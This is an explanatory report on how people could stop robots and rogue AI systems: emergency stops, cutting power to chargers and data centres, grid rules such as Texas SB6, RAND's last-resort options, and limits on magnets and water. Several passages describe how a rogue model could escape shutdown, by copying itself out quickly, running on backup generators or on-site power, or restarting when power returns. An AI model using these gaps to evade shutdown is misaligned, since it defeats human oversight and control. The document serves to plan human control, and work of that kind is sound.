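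KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that the robot kept marching in place while being held and was eventually deactivated. An employee said the only consequence was some spilled sauce.

Haidilao denies that the robot malfunctioned. *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying* (Min, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table, where the limited space affected its movement. That may well be true, and if so, the case shows that a robot can need stopping even when all its parts work and its software does what somebody told it to do.

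The weak point was the way to stop the robot. To use a phone app, a worker has to find the phone, unlock it, open the app and choose the right command, all while holding on to a moving machine. A restaurant could find this problem before opening by starting the robot's most vigorous routine in an empty room and asking the newest employee to stop it. If that takes longer than two or three seconds, the robot needs a stop button that staff can wear, or more distance from the tables.

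### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The complaint alleges that Figure fired Gruendel for raising safety concerns. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop button to protect employees working near the robots, and the company cooperated at first but then more or less abandoned the effort.

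*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the complaint, lists further allegations. Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable stop controls. One malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in it and narrowly missing an employee.

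According to a law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and was dismissed on 2 September 2025, a few days after sending the most detailed of these warnings. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit the "falsehoods" in court. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that no trial had tested Gruendel's claims by early December 2026, so they remain one side's account.

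Gruendel claims to have found no formal system for reporting incidents on joining the company. Of the allegations, this matters most for testing, because without records of near misses a manufacturer cannot tell how often people need the stop, whether it works or how long they take to press it. It then has to guess at all three when deciding how often to test the stop. The records should go to someone outside the product team, who should also have to approve the removal of any stop function, because an engineer with a launch date to meet has a reason to see an emergency stop as a delay.

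## Cutting off electricity

Cutting off electricity works even if a machine doesn't respond to commands. Every robot has to recharge, and a model that runs in a data centre stops when its computers lose power. By comparison, a stop button halts one robot, and a remote command halts only the robots whose receivers still work.

People can cut the power to the robot's battery or charger, to the site where it works, or to the data centre that runs its model.

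| Where | Who can cut the power | How soon the robots stop | What else goes dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery or charger | Anyone who can safely reach the robot or the charger's circuit breaker | At once if someone removes the battery; after hours if only the charger is off | Other equipment on the same circuit |
| Working site | The site manager, or the local utility | At once for mains-powered machines without backup; after hours for those with batteries | Lighting, lifts, refrigeration, computers |
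| Data centre | Its operator, for every source of power; the grid operator, for the grid supply only | Within seconds of the computers stopping if the robots wait for the model; otherwise not at all | Every other service on those computers |

Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for the party with technical control over a means of shutdown, which may not be the company that developed or owns the AI. A data centre's power has at least two intervention owners, and the grid operator has the weaker control.

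Switching off a charger is slow but gentle, because a humanoid that cannot recharge still has hours in which to sit down.

### Robots on battery power

A humanoid with a 2 kWh battery that draws 500 W on average runs for

2,000 Wh / 500 W = 4 hours.

Current products are close to this. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the Figure 03 has a 2.3 kWh battery and runs for five hours at peak performance, an average draw of 460 W. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists a battery life of four hours for the Atlas humanoid, or two with heavy lifting. The household robot NEO runs for about four hours on 842 Wh, according to Humanoid Hub's *1X NEO*.

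Spare batteries extend these times. Atlas swaps its own battery in three minutes, and a battery takes an hour and a half to charge. Each one therefore spends 4 hours in a robot and 1.5 hours on a charger, so eight robots need about 11 batteries to work around the clock. If the mains fails at a random moment, those 11 batteries are on average half full. Together they hold 22 hours of work, or

22 / 8 = 2.75 hours per robot.

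Heavy lifting would halve that time, and eight more charged batteries on a shelf would add four hours. A site that wants to be able to stop its robots by cutting the mains should therefore keep few charged spares and lock them up.

Rapid charging can replace spares. Agility Robotics wants the next version of its Digit humanoid to work more than 20 hours a day this way, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. Such a robot has to keep returning to a charger, where staff can find it and switch it off.

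Robots need so little power that cutting off their electricity may not stop them. Atlas charges from an ordinary 110 V supply. A single 400 W solar panel produces 2 kWh in five hours of full sun, enough for four hours of work a day. Cutting off a building's electricity stops only the robots that cannot charge elsewhere, such as in the building next door.

A grid operator also cannot single out robots. At 500 W each, 200,000 working humanoids use 100 MW, as much as one large data centre, but they draw it through thousands of ordinary connections that also supply shops and homes. A data centre of that size has its own connection, so it is much easier to cut off separately.

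### How long a data centre runs without the grid

Cutting a data centre's grid supply does not stop its computers. Batteries take over immediately, and backup generators start a few seconds later, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). How long the computers then keep running depends mainly on the generators' fuel supply.

Suppose a 100 MW data centre stores enough diesel for 48 hours. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh, of which a generator turns roughly 40 per cent into electricity, so the site needs

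100 MW × 48 h = 4,800 MWh

4,800,000 kWh / 4 kWh per litre = 1.2 million litres.

Diesel reserves vary by site. Running for twelve hours would take 300,000 litres, and running for three days would take 1.8 million. Hydrogen fuel cells are another option. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites a report that Microsoft and Caterpillar used them to power a data centre for 48 hours.

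Once the tanks run dry, the generators depend on fuel deliveries, which police could stop at the gate. The generators burn 25,000 litres an hour, so a tanker carrying 30,000 litres keeps them running for 72 minutes, and the site needs 20 deliveries a day. A 1,000 MW site would need 200 a day, so its owner would have good reason to install a more permanent source of power.

| Source on site | How long it lasts without the grid | Who outside the site can still cut it off |
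|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Minutes | Nobody needs to |
| Diesel generators | Two days in the example | Fuel suppliers, or police on the access road |
| Gas turbines | As long as gas flows | The pipeline operator |
| Nuclear reactor | Typically a year or more between refuellings | Nobody directly; a regulator can order the reactor's operator to shut it down |

The grid operator cannot cut off a site that runs on its own gas turbines or reactor. Closing a valve on the gas pipeline would still stop the turbines quickly, because a 100 MW plant burns about 25,000 cubic metres of gas an hour and can store little of it. However, the same pipeline may also supply gas for heating homes.

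Two days is far too long if the model might spread. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer a one-terabyte model in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Whoever shuts down the data centre should therefore disconnect its network first, then cut the batteries, generators and grid supply together. Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off control that cuts all three supplies, installed to protect firefighters and electricians. The data centre's own staff can use it to cut the power in seconds, while a grid operator might need more than two days.

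### Levers before an emergency

Governments and utilities could use their control over electricity well before anyone has to shut down an AI system, starting when a developer applies for a grid connection. The utility could refuse the connection until the developer has disclosed what kind of AI the site will run and shown that people can shut it down.

Such a condition would influence developers because grid connections are scarce. According to Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, but the grid work takes five to ten years. Of the nine grid operators they compare, those in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had stopped accepting new applications. The Netherlands has also ranked applicants by social importance since January 2026, favouring housing, hospitals, schools and defence. A similar rule could favour data centres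 with a proven shutdown system.

Some utilities already treat one kind of computing differently. Quebec's electricity company, Hydro-Québec, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining and can charge customers extra for concealing it. AI is harder to classify because the same chips can train a model one week and handle a hospital's computing the next.

Once the site is running, a meter shows how much electricity it uses but not what for. *From Grid to Chip* describes how AI chips cause rapid, simultaneous changes in demand, which might reveal a training run. However, batteries and power electronics on the site can smooth these changes before they reach the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that measuring a whole site's power reveals little if other energy-intensive computing shares the building. For example, a rogue model using 2 MW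 at a 100 MW site would not stand out in the total.

Meters are more useful for confirming that a shutdown has worked, provided they are installed between the computers and all their power sources. A meter on the grid connection reads zero both when the computers have stopped and when they are running on generators.

Limiting extra capacity is a slower measure. Northern Virginia's data centres can draw 11,300 MW, and developers plan another 37,500 MW, according to Song and colleagues' figures for the state. Refusing all new connections there would prevent most of the growth but leave every existing computer running. Existing sites could also do more computing each year within the same power limit by installing more efficient chips. Replacing all of a site's chips with ones twice as efficient would double its computing.

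### Levers for the emergency itself

Emergency curtailment means ordering a customer to reduce its load. Hydro-Québec can make cryptocurrency miners cut their load to 5 per cent of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. For an AI data centre, 5 per cent might be enough to keep the lights, locks and fire alarms working. Two hours' notice is enough for managing electricity demand on a cold evening, but it would be much too slow for stopping a model that was attacking other systems.

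Grid operators limit how fast a large site can change its load. Alberta's operator allows at most 10 MW a minute, and Denmark's allows 60. A 1,000 MW data centre would therefore need 100 minutes to shut down in Alberta and about 17 in Denmark. An operator could waive the limit in an emergency, but if several large sites disconnected at once, the jump in voltage and frequency might trip equipment elsewhere. Grid operators should work out beforehand which sites they can disconnect together.

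An order to curtail power use also depends on the data centre's staff obeying it. Mandatory disconnection equipment would remove that dependence. The switch should be as independent of the AI as a robot's stop circuit. It also has to be installed between the backup power sources and the computers, or the batteries and generators will keep supplying power.

The type of switch determines what happens if a control wire is cut. A common kind of circuit breaker needs a pulse of current to open, so it stays closed and the power stays on. Another kind opens when its control current disappears, like the contacts of an emergency stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls for fail-safe behaviour, with disconnection as the default if someone compromises the mechanism. That is right for a building that only trains AI models, but if the building also runs an ambulance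 service's dispatch system, a broken wire should raise an alarm instead of cutting the power.

These measures won't restrain a data centre with its own power station unless the rules also cover private generation. Regulators could require every on-site generator to have the same external disconnect as the grid supply, and could treat fuel contracts as part of the shutdown plan. Some current policies encourage on-site generation. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required data centres of 10 MVA or more to provide generation on site or nearby, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, plans a fast track for customers who bring their own. Both policies are sensible responses to a shortage of electricity, but the data centres best able to keep running without the grid could open soonest as a result.

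### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas already requires some disconnection equipment because of growing electricity demand, not concern about rogue AI. ERCOT, which operates the state's main grid, expected 130 to 150 GW of additional demand by 2030, on top of a 2024 peak of 86 GW, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). By October 2025, customers were waiting for large connections totalling 205 GW, 70 per cent of it for data centres, according to *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025).

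The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires a utility to have a procedure for cutting a customer's load, and any equipment the procedure needs, before it connects that customer at transmission voltage. The procedure is for emergencies when supply falls so short that utilities have to disconnect customers to save the grid. The rule covers customers connected after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

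A second provision requires new or expanded sites above a threshold, normally 75 MW, to disclose backup generators that can carry at least half their demand. When ERCOT has used up almost all its other reserves, it may have the utility order these sites to either run their generators or cut their load.

Both choices free up the same power for the grid, but only one stops an AI, because a data centre that complies with the order by starting its generators keeps its models running. The law's voluntary programme also lets participants switch to backup generation, according to Utility Dive, and it gives them at least 24 hours' notice.

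The law covers private power stations only when a new large customer wants to take electricity directly from an existing plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan, and the state's utility commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or set conditions. These conditions may require the customer to reduce its load during certain events. If the commission misses its deadline, the plan is treated as approved. The procedure does not apply to a plant built specially for the data centre.

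To turn the Texas law into an off-switch for AI, legislators would have to add a trigger other than a power shortage, remove the option of running generators, and cover sites connected before 2026. The law is a useful precedent for when to require a switch. A customer that badly wants a connection will accept a switch as a condition of getting one, whereas adding a switch later means interrupting a working data centre.

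### Finding the right data centre

Cutting off electricity requires knowing which building to cut off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need to halt dangerous AI, beginning with the location of the chips.

They propose tracking chips from the manufacturer to the data centre, concentrating them in a few registered sites, and inspecting those sites. They rate shipment tracking and inspections as ready to use, and concentrating the chips as needing significant work. Chips that report their own location are the least ready and have no working prototype.

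Electricity infrastructure helps to identify undeclared sites. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. These lines are hard to hide. An on-site power station would make them unnecessary, but it would need a pipeline or a reactor, which are also hard to hide.

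In an emergency, investigators would have to trace a rogue AI to particular machines, for instance through its network address. Barnett and colleagues expect shutdown to be fairly straightforward if the AI is running only in data centres. If copies are running on personal computers, finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and it is unclear whether anyone could shut such a system down. They list shutting down parts of the grid, electromagnetic weapons and cyberweapons as possible subjects for research.

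### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that an AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. It assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A strong pulse from one weapon covers about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take

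15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Even then, the effect on computers is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold. The power grid would probably suffer more than the data centres. Other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. The AI's shielded robots could also keep working after people had crippled their own infrastructure.

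Another measure is to shut down the internet, which would stop an AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer doubts anyone could shut it down completely, because the network has so many redundant routes. Hospitals, banks and power companies would lose a service they rely on, while a capable AI might find a way around the shutdown. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it, and to organise that work without the internet.

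The last option is to release other AI programs, either to find and delete the rogue AI or to use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks this is comparatively likely to work and less destructive, but it remains speculative, and a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but says these would probably be better than a pulse where authorities can identify specific targets.

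Gruetzemacher ranks these responses to a rogue AI by severity. Shutting down a single facility is among the mildest, followed by cutting off whole groups of data centres, segmenting networks and recalling robots. Widespread shutdown of power and production is the most severe, because the loss of medical care, food and water would probably affect billions of people. The severity of cutting electricity therefore depends on whether the cut is confined to a data centre.

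### Copies and onboard models

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that switching off an AI works only if people recognise the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard.

The second condition fails once a model has been copied. If the model is already running in other countries, or its developer has published it for anyone to download, turning off one data centre reduces the computing power available to it but leaves complete copies elsewhere. Shutting down a few large sites might still reduce thousands of running copies to a handful, because a large model runs slowly or not at all on a home computer. This argument is weaker for robots, whose models have to be small enough to fit inside them.

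Shutting down a data centre does not stop robots that run their models on board, as NEO can with its own Nvidia computer. Their owners would have to stop them one by one or wait for the batteries to run down. The shutdown would still prevent the data centre from sending them new instructions and updates, but this would help only if the danger came from the data centre and had not yet reached the robots.

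Cutting power to both the data centre and the chargers would work better than cutting either alone. Operators would first disconnect the data centre, then send the fleet a stop command, then switch off the chargers. Robots that missed the command would have a few hours of battery left, and staff would know which buildings to watch.

### Hospitals on the same line

A feeder is a power line that runs from a substation to a group of customers. If a utility opens the breaker at the substation to stop the robots in a warehouse, everyone else on the feeder loses power too. A hospital would have generators, but a patient on a ventilator at home might have only a small battery.

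The usual remedy is a separate feeder or, more cheaply, a remotely operated switch on the warehouse's own connection. Large data centres rarely pose this problem, because they connect to the transmission network through their own substations. Warehouses and small data centres are more likely to share a line with other customers, and a utility could check for a shared line before approving a fleet of robots.

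A hospital can also depend on a data centre hundreds of miles away for its patient records or appointment system, and separate power lines do not remove that dependence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends data centres that run only AI, so that enforcement does not affect other computing, and expects this to be feasible within one or two years. Such data centres would be much easier to decide to shut down, though less so as hospitals come to depend on the AI itself. An operator that cannot put its customers in separate buildings could at least put them in separate rooms, each with its own disconnect.

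### False alarms and rehearsals

Suppose that automatic monitors check 1,000 data centres every day, and that one check in 10,000 wrongly reports a rogue AI. If each report cut the power, false alarms would shut down about 36 data centres a year, and operators would soon find ways to disable the switch.

People who cannot tell where an attack comes from may also cut off power to the wrong building, or hesitate to cut off the right one. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need.

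The remedy is to start with steps that are easy to undo. An alarm could automatically disconnect the suspect room from the network, which takes a second and does no lasting damage, while a person decides whether to cut the power. Gruetzemacher similarly favours automatic breakers for small, quickly reversible cuts but generally not for widespread shutdowns, where a false alarm would do too much harm.

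Developers save the state of a large training run at intervals, so a sudden power cut destroys only the work done since the last save. A run that saves every hour loses half an hour of work on average. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) models a data centre that may shut down only at these save points. That rule is reasonable when the purpose is to help the grid, but an emergency switch has to work at any time.

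Rehearsing a shutdown reveals faults that diagrams don't show. Once a year, a data centre could move its essential services elsewhere, save its training runs and open the main disconnect. Staff would check that the generators stayed off, that the reading on the meter downstream of them fell to the expected level, and that the people named in the plan could reach the switch at night. A warehouse could cut its mains power on a quiet Sunday and time how long each robot kept moving. Gruetzemacher points out that rehearsals have another benefit, because officials who know that the harm from a shutdown will be manageable are more likely to order one when they need it.

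The rehearsal should include turning the power back on. Computers normally restart whatever they were running before, so a dangerous AI could start running again when power returns. Gruetzemacher therefore wants systems to restart in a restricted diagnostic mode and stay in it until people have confirmed that the threat is gone. For robots, that means leaving the chargers off until someone has checked the software on each machine, because a robot whose battery ran out may otherwise resume what it was doing once recharged.

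## Restricting minerals, parts and water

Cutting off electricity will not stop a robot that can charge from a solar panel. But the robot's motors, battery and computer eventually wear out, and replacements need materials that come from a few countries and companies. Withholding those materials would limit how many robots and AI data centres people can build, and would slowly reduce the number already running.

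### Who has proposed it

Explicit proposals to restrict AI by withholding minerals or water are hard to find. The closest general argument is in *Can't we just unplug it?*, which says the main way to halt an expanding system is "to remove or protect the resources used for expansion", or to slow it by other means. The essay adds that people often have to wait until the resources run out, as with some wildfires. The resource it discusses is computing power, and it argues that licensing would probably not help much once an AI was copying itself.

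In *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross*, Butler (2025) calls for an international treaty that would keep AI out of robot bodies, aircraft, ships and road vehicles. The treaty would also keep AI out of power grids, waterworks and other infrastructure, but it would not withhold water from AI.

Proposals to control a material input are usually about chips, as in Barnett and colleagues' tracking plan. Whether such controls would work for magnets or water depends on how those supplies are organised, and recent trade disputes provide some evidence.

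### Where few suppliers stand

An electric motor turns because the current in its coils pushes against magnets. Stronger magnets allow smaller motors, which matters in a robot's elbow. The strongest common type combines iron and boron with neodymium, one of a group of 17 metals called rare earths. Manufacturers often add two others, dysprosium and terbium, to keep the magnet strong when it gets hot. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company's Optimus humanoid needs these magnets so its arm motors can fit in a small space without overheating or breaking. Tesla's cars mostly do not need them, according to Fortune.

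Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate from each other. Miners dig up and concentrate the ore, refiners separate it into oxides and turn these into metal, and magnet makers press powdered alloy into shape and bake (sinter) it. Each stage has fewer suppliers than the one before. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent of them and made 94 per cent of sintered magnets. In 2005 its share of sintered magnets was about half.

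China does 80 to 90 per cent of the world's refining of silicon and gallium, as well as rare earths, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund.

| Input | Who supplies it | What else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China makes 94% of the sintered ones | Electric cars, wind turbines, factory motors, weapons |
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia designs most of them; TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan | Every large AI data centre |
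| Gallium and silicon | China refines 80–90% | Most electronics |
| Battery materials | China is a leading refiner | Electric cars, phones, storage for power grids |
| Copper | Mines in many countries | Almost everything electrical |

Restricting copper would be a poor way to limit AI. Data centres may need more than half a million tonnes of it a year by 2030, but that is only about 2 per cent of world demand, so a shortage large enough to stop them would also stop many other uses of copper. Magnets and chips are the two inputs with the fewest suppliers.

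### The magnet licences of 2025

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. This is the best available test of what a restriction on robots might do, though nobody intended it to restrict them.

China's rare earth curbs disrupted supply within weeks. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers outside China cut production or closed plants for a time. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reports that by 22 April Musk had told investors that the "magnet issue" had affected production of Optimus. The expected delay was a matter of weeks. China later granted licences and exports recovered, although magnets made elsewhere remained much more expensive.

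The episode shows that manufacturers keep few spare magnets, so a cut in supply quickly affects factories. It doesn't show what a permanent cut would do, because China kept issuing export licences. The restrictions didn't directly affect Chinese robot makers, who need no export licence to buy magnets at home. The industry also kept growing, and by March 2026 the market research firm Adamas Intelligence expected humanoid production to reach the low tens of thousands a year by 2026 or 2027.

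The April 2025 rules are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry was still discussing the approval of individual licences for European buyers in October 2026. In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which would have added five more elements and covered foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended them a month later and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

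### Magnets cannot tell a robot from a washing machine

A humanoid contains 3.5 to 4 kg of rare-earth magnets, according to industry estimates cited by Argus Media. One million humanoids would therefore need at least

1,000,000 × 3.5 kg = 3,500 tonnes.

China's factories can make more than 240,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and a million humanoids would take about 1.5 per cent of that. At the current production rate of 30,000 humanoids a year, the industry needs 105 tonnes, or 0.04 per cent. If China halved its magnet output, the remainder would still be more than 1,000 times what humanoid makers use.

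They could probably also outbid other buyers. If a shortage raised the price of magnets tenfold from, say, $100 a kilogram, the magnets in a humanoid would cost $3,500 instead of $350. The buyer of a $50,000 machine might well accept that. Makers of fans and power tools would be priced out first.

Only an end-use control could single out robots, because it makes a licence depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. China already applies one. It asked Tesla for assurances that the magnets in its Optimus robots would not be used for military purposes, according to The Standard. A licensing authority could also ask for proof that a robot has an independent stop circuit.

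Such assurances are hard to check, since a magnet bought for a washing machine will also work in a robot. Auditors could compare the magnets a company buys with the products it sells. But even if they accounted for 99 per cent of 240,000 tonnes, the remaining 2,400 tonnes would be enough for nearly 700,000 humanoids.

### Controls on joints and whole robots

Parts that have few other uses are easier to control. From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for some legged robots and for the powerful joints that move them. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) defines such a joint as a single unit containing a motor, gearbox, position sensor and drive. The rules cover joints that produce both more than 200 newton-metres of torque (enough to hold up 20 kg at the end of a one-metre arm) and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of their own weight.

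A walking robot needs a licence if it meets any one of several conditions, such as weighing at least 80 kg with its battery, reaching 20 km/h or climbing a 30 cm step. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can join together into a controlled machine. Joints need one only if their maker designed them for a controlled robot. Most humanoids and their joints therefore fall outside the hardware rules, but the rules on software and know-how apply to legged robots of every kind (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*).

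Numerical limits give manufacturers a reason to build robots that fall just below them, such as one that runs at 19 km/h. The Chinese rules partly address this by requiring exporters to declare the specifications of any product close to a limit, and customs officials can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration. A regulator concerned about AI could copy the declaration requirement to learn how many machines fall just below a limit.

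On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, put foreign-made advanced robots on a list of products that cannot get the approval they need for sale, according to CAICT's *United States*. The ban covers new devices, including humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that navigate by themselves. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that it could hurt American developers, who rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop their own AI.

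Under their current rules, both governments can distinguish robots from other products, such as washing machines, but neither asks whether anyone can stop the robots. The rules also do little to limit the number of robots, because Chinese companies can still sell to each other and American companies can build their own.

### Power for whoever holds the chokepoint

A government that can withhold magnets for safety can also withhold them for other reasons. In January 2026 China tightened its controls on goods with possible military uses bound for Japan. Its magnet exports to Japan were down 52.2 per cent on the year in July and 17.1 per cent in August (China Economic Review, *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue*, 2026). Shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, down 13 per cent on the year (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports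 to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). But China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026), so a shortage of magnets is unlikely to explain these declines.

The most serious objection to using magnets as a safety measure is that only China could currently restrict them worldwide, and it would have little reason to apply the restriction to its own robot industry. Other countries would then have fewer robots while China had as many as before. They would reasonably see the restriction as an attempt to dominate the industry, even if China justified it on safety grounds.

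They would also try to escape it. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to use less, and its demand fell by 30 per cent. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of vulnerable imports for every country outside China would cost about $200 million a year to maintain. Full enforcement of the suspended rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production at risk in those countries, so the stockpile looks very cheap by comparison.

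New factories will take longer. Even with planned expansions, existing magnet plants outside China would meet well under 20 per cent of non-Chinese demand in 2035. Meeting all of it would take about $60 billion of investment in mines, refineries and magnet plants over a decade. Refining outside China is growing, but from a small base, according to the Bank of Finland bulletin *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (BOFIT, 2026). China's dominance of the supply chain will therefore probably last into the 2030s.

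A joint agreement would be fairer and might be more stable. China dominates magnets, the United States and Taiwan dominate advanced chips, and a capable humanoid needs both. For now each side could slow the other's production, which gives both some reason to negotiate. But China is building its own chip industry, and the United States leads the planned magnet projects outside China. If both efforts succeed, the two sides will lose this leverage over each other.

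### How slowly a fleet shrinks

Suppose that governments did agree to stop all production of new robots. If the robots last eight years on average and retire at a constant rate, the share still working after t years is

e^(−t/8),

which falls to half when t = 8 × ln 2 ≈ 5.5 years. A tenth of the fleet would still be working after 18 years.

The result depends on how robots age and on what people do with the old ones.

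| Assumption | Time to halve the fleet |
|---|---|
| Constant rate of retirement, eight years on average | 5.5 years |
| Every robot lasts exactly eight years; ages evenly spread | 4 years |
| Every robot lasts exactly eight years; fleet had been doubling yearly | 7 years |
| Constant rate; no spare parts, so the average life falls to four years | 2.8 years |
| Constant rate; magnets from old robots go into new ones, with 20% lost | 28 years |

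The third row is the most realistic for a young industry, because half the robots in a fleet that doubles every year are less than a year old. The last row assumes a ban on new magnets but not on new robots. Magnets do not wear out as gearboxes do, so old motors could supply most of the magnets for new ones. The IEA expects recycling to reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by at most 35 per cent by 2050, but that figure covers all products, including small electronics that people throw away. A company that owned its robots could recover a much larger share of their rare earths.

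A halt is much better at preventing growth than at reversing it. A fleet of one million that doubled every year would reach about 45 million in 5.5 years. With a complete halt, it would shrink to half a million over the same period.

Stockpiling magnets could delay the effects of a restriction. The 3,500 tonnes of magnets needed for a million humanoids would cost $350 million at $100 a kilogram and fit in 175 shipping containers carrying 20 tonnes each. With that stock, a company with 10,000 robots could double its fleet every year for almost seven years without buying more magnets. A restriction on magnets would therefore have to begin before anyone saw a reason to stockpile them.

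Engineers can also design motors without rare earths. S&P Global's *CES 2026* describes prototypes from Niron Magnetics and Bimotal that use iron nitride magnets and are intended for vehicles and robots. If these magnets prove weaker in practice, a wheeled warehouse robot can compensate with bigger motors, but a humanoid's arm has little room for them. A rare-earth shortage might therefore change the shape of robots more than the number built.

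Batteries wear out sooner than motors, so withholding them would take effect faster. An Atlas battery in round-the-clock use goes through almost 1,600 charging cycles a year. If it lasts 2,000 cycles, it needs replacing after 15 months. But withholding batteries would be difficult because their cells are so widely available. One 60 kWh electric car pack contains enough cells for 30 humanoids with 2 kWh each, and a competent workshop could repack them.

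### Water

Robots hardly need water, so cutting it off would not stop them. If restricting water works at all, it works on the data centres that run AI models and on the factories that make chips and process minerals.

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and each kilogram that evaporates carries away about 2,400 kJ of heat. A 100 MW site that relied entirely on this would use

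100,000 kW / 2,400 kJ per kg ≈ 42 kg per second,

or about 3.6 million litres a day. Van de Graaf reports that cooling takes millions of gallons a day, which fits sites somewhat larger than this one.

If the site kept 12 hours of water in a tank, closing the supply would have no effect until the tank ran out. If 500 tonnes of water were then still circulating in the pipes, it would warm by 10 °C in three and a half minutes, and the computers would have to slow down or shut off. The operator could bring in water by road, but that would take 120 tankers a day, six times as many as the same site needs for diesel.

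Cutting off a data centre's water is slower than opening an electrical disconnect, but it may work where the grid operator can't cut the power. A data centre with its own gas turbines or reactor still has to get rid of its heat. If the water comes through a public main, the water company can close the valve. If it comes from a river or the site's own well, somebody has to get to the pump to shut it off.

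Closed-loop cooling removes most of this leverage. The same water circulates between the chips and outdoor radiators, where fans cool it, and almost none escapes. If the 500 tonnes in the loop leaked at 1 per cent a month, one tanker would replace six months of losses. The fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporation does, particularly in hot weather, so some sites cool with air for most of the year and evaporate water only on the hottest days. Cutting off water to these sites would matter only in summer. Two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in areas short of water, which gives their owners a reason to choose closed loops, so water restrictions will probably lose their effect in the driest areas first.

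The harm to other people depends on which valve closes. Closing the data centre's own branch would leave 3.6 million litres a day for its neighbours, enough for 24,000 people at 150 litres each. The fire sprinklers would need a separate supply. Closing the main for the whole district would take water from homes and hospitals, and nobody could justify that when the electrical disconnect is in the same building as the computers.

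Outside an emergency, a data centre is more likely to take water from its neighbours than to have its own supply cut off. AFP's *UK engineers warn on AI risks to environment* (2025) reports a warning from British engineering bodies that AI's growth could create competition for drinking water. Residents in Arizona, Spain and Singapore have already fought over data centres' water use. As a condition of connecting a new site, a water company could require a separate branch with a valve that staff can reach from outside the fence.

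Most of the water that AI uses goes to the power stations that supply its electricity. Cutting off a power station's cooling water would cut off that electricity, and everyone else on the grid would lose power too.

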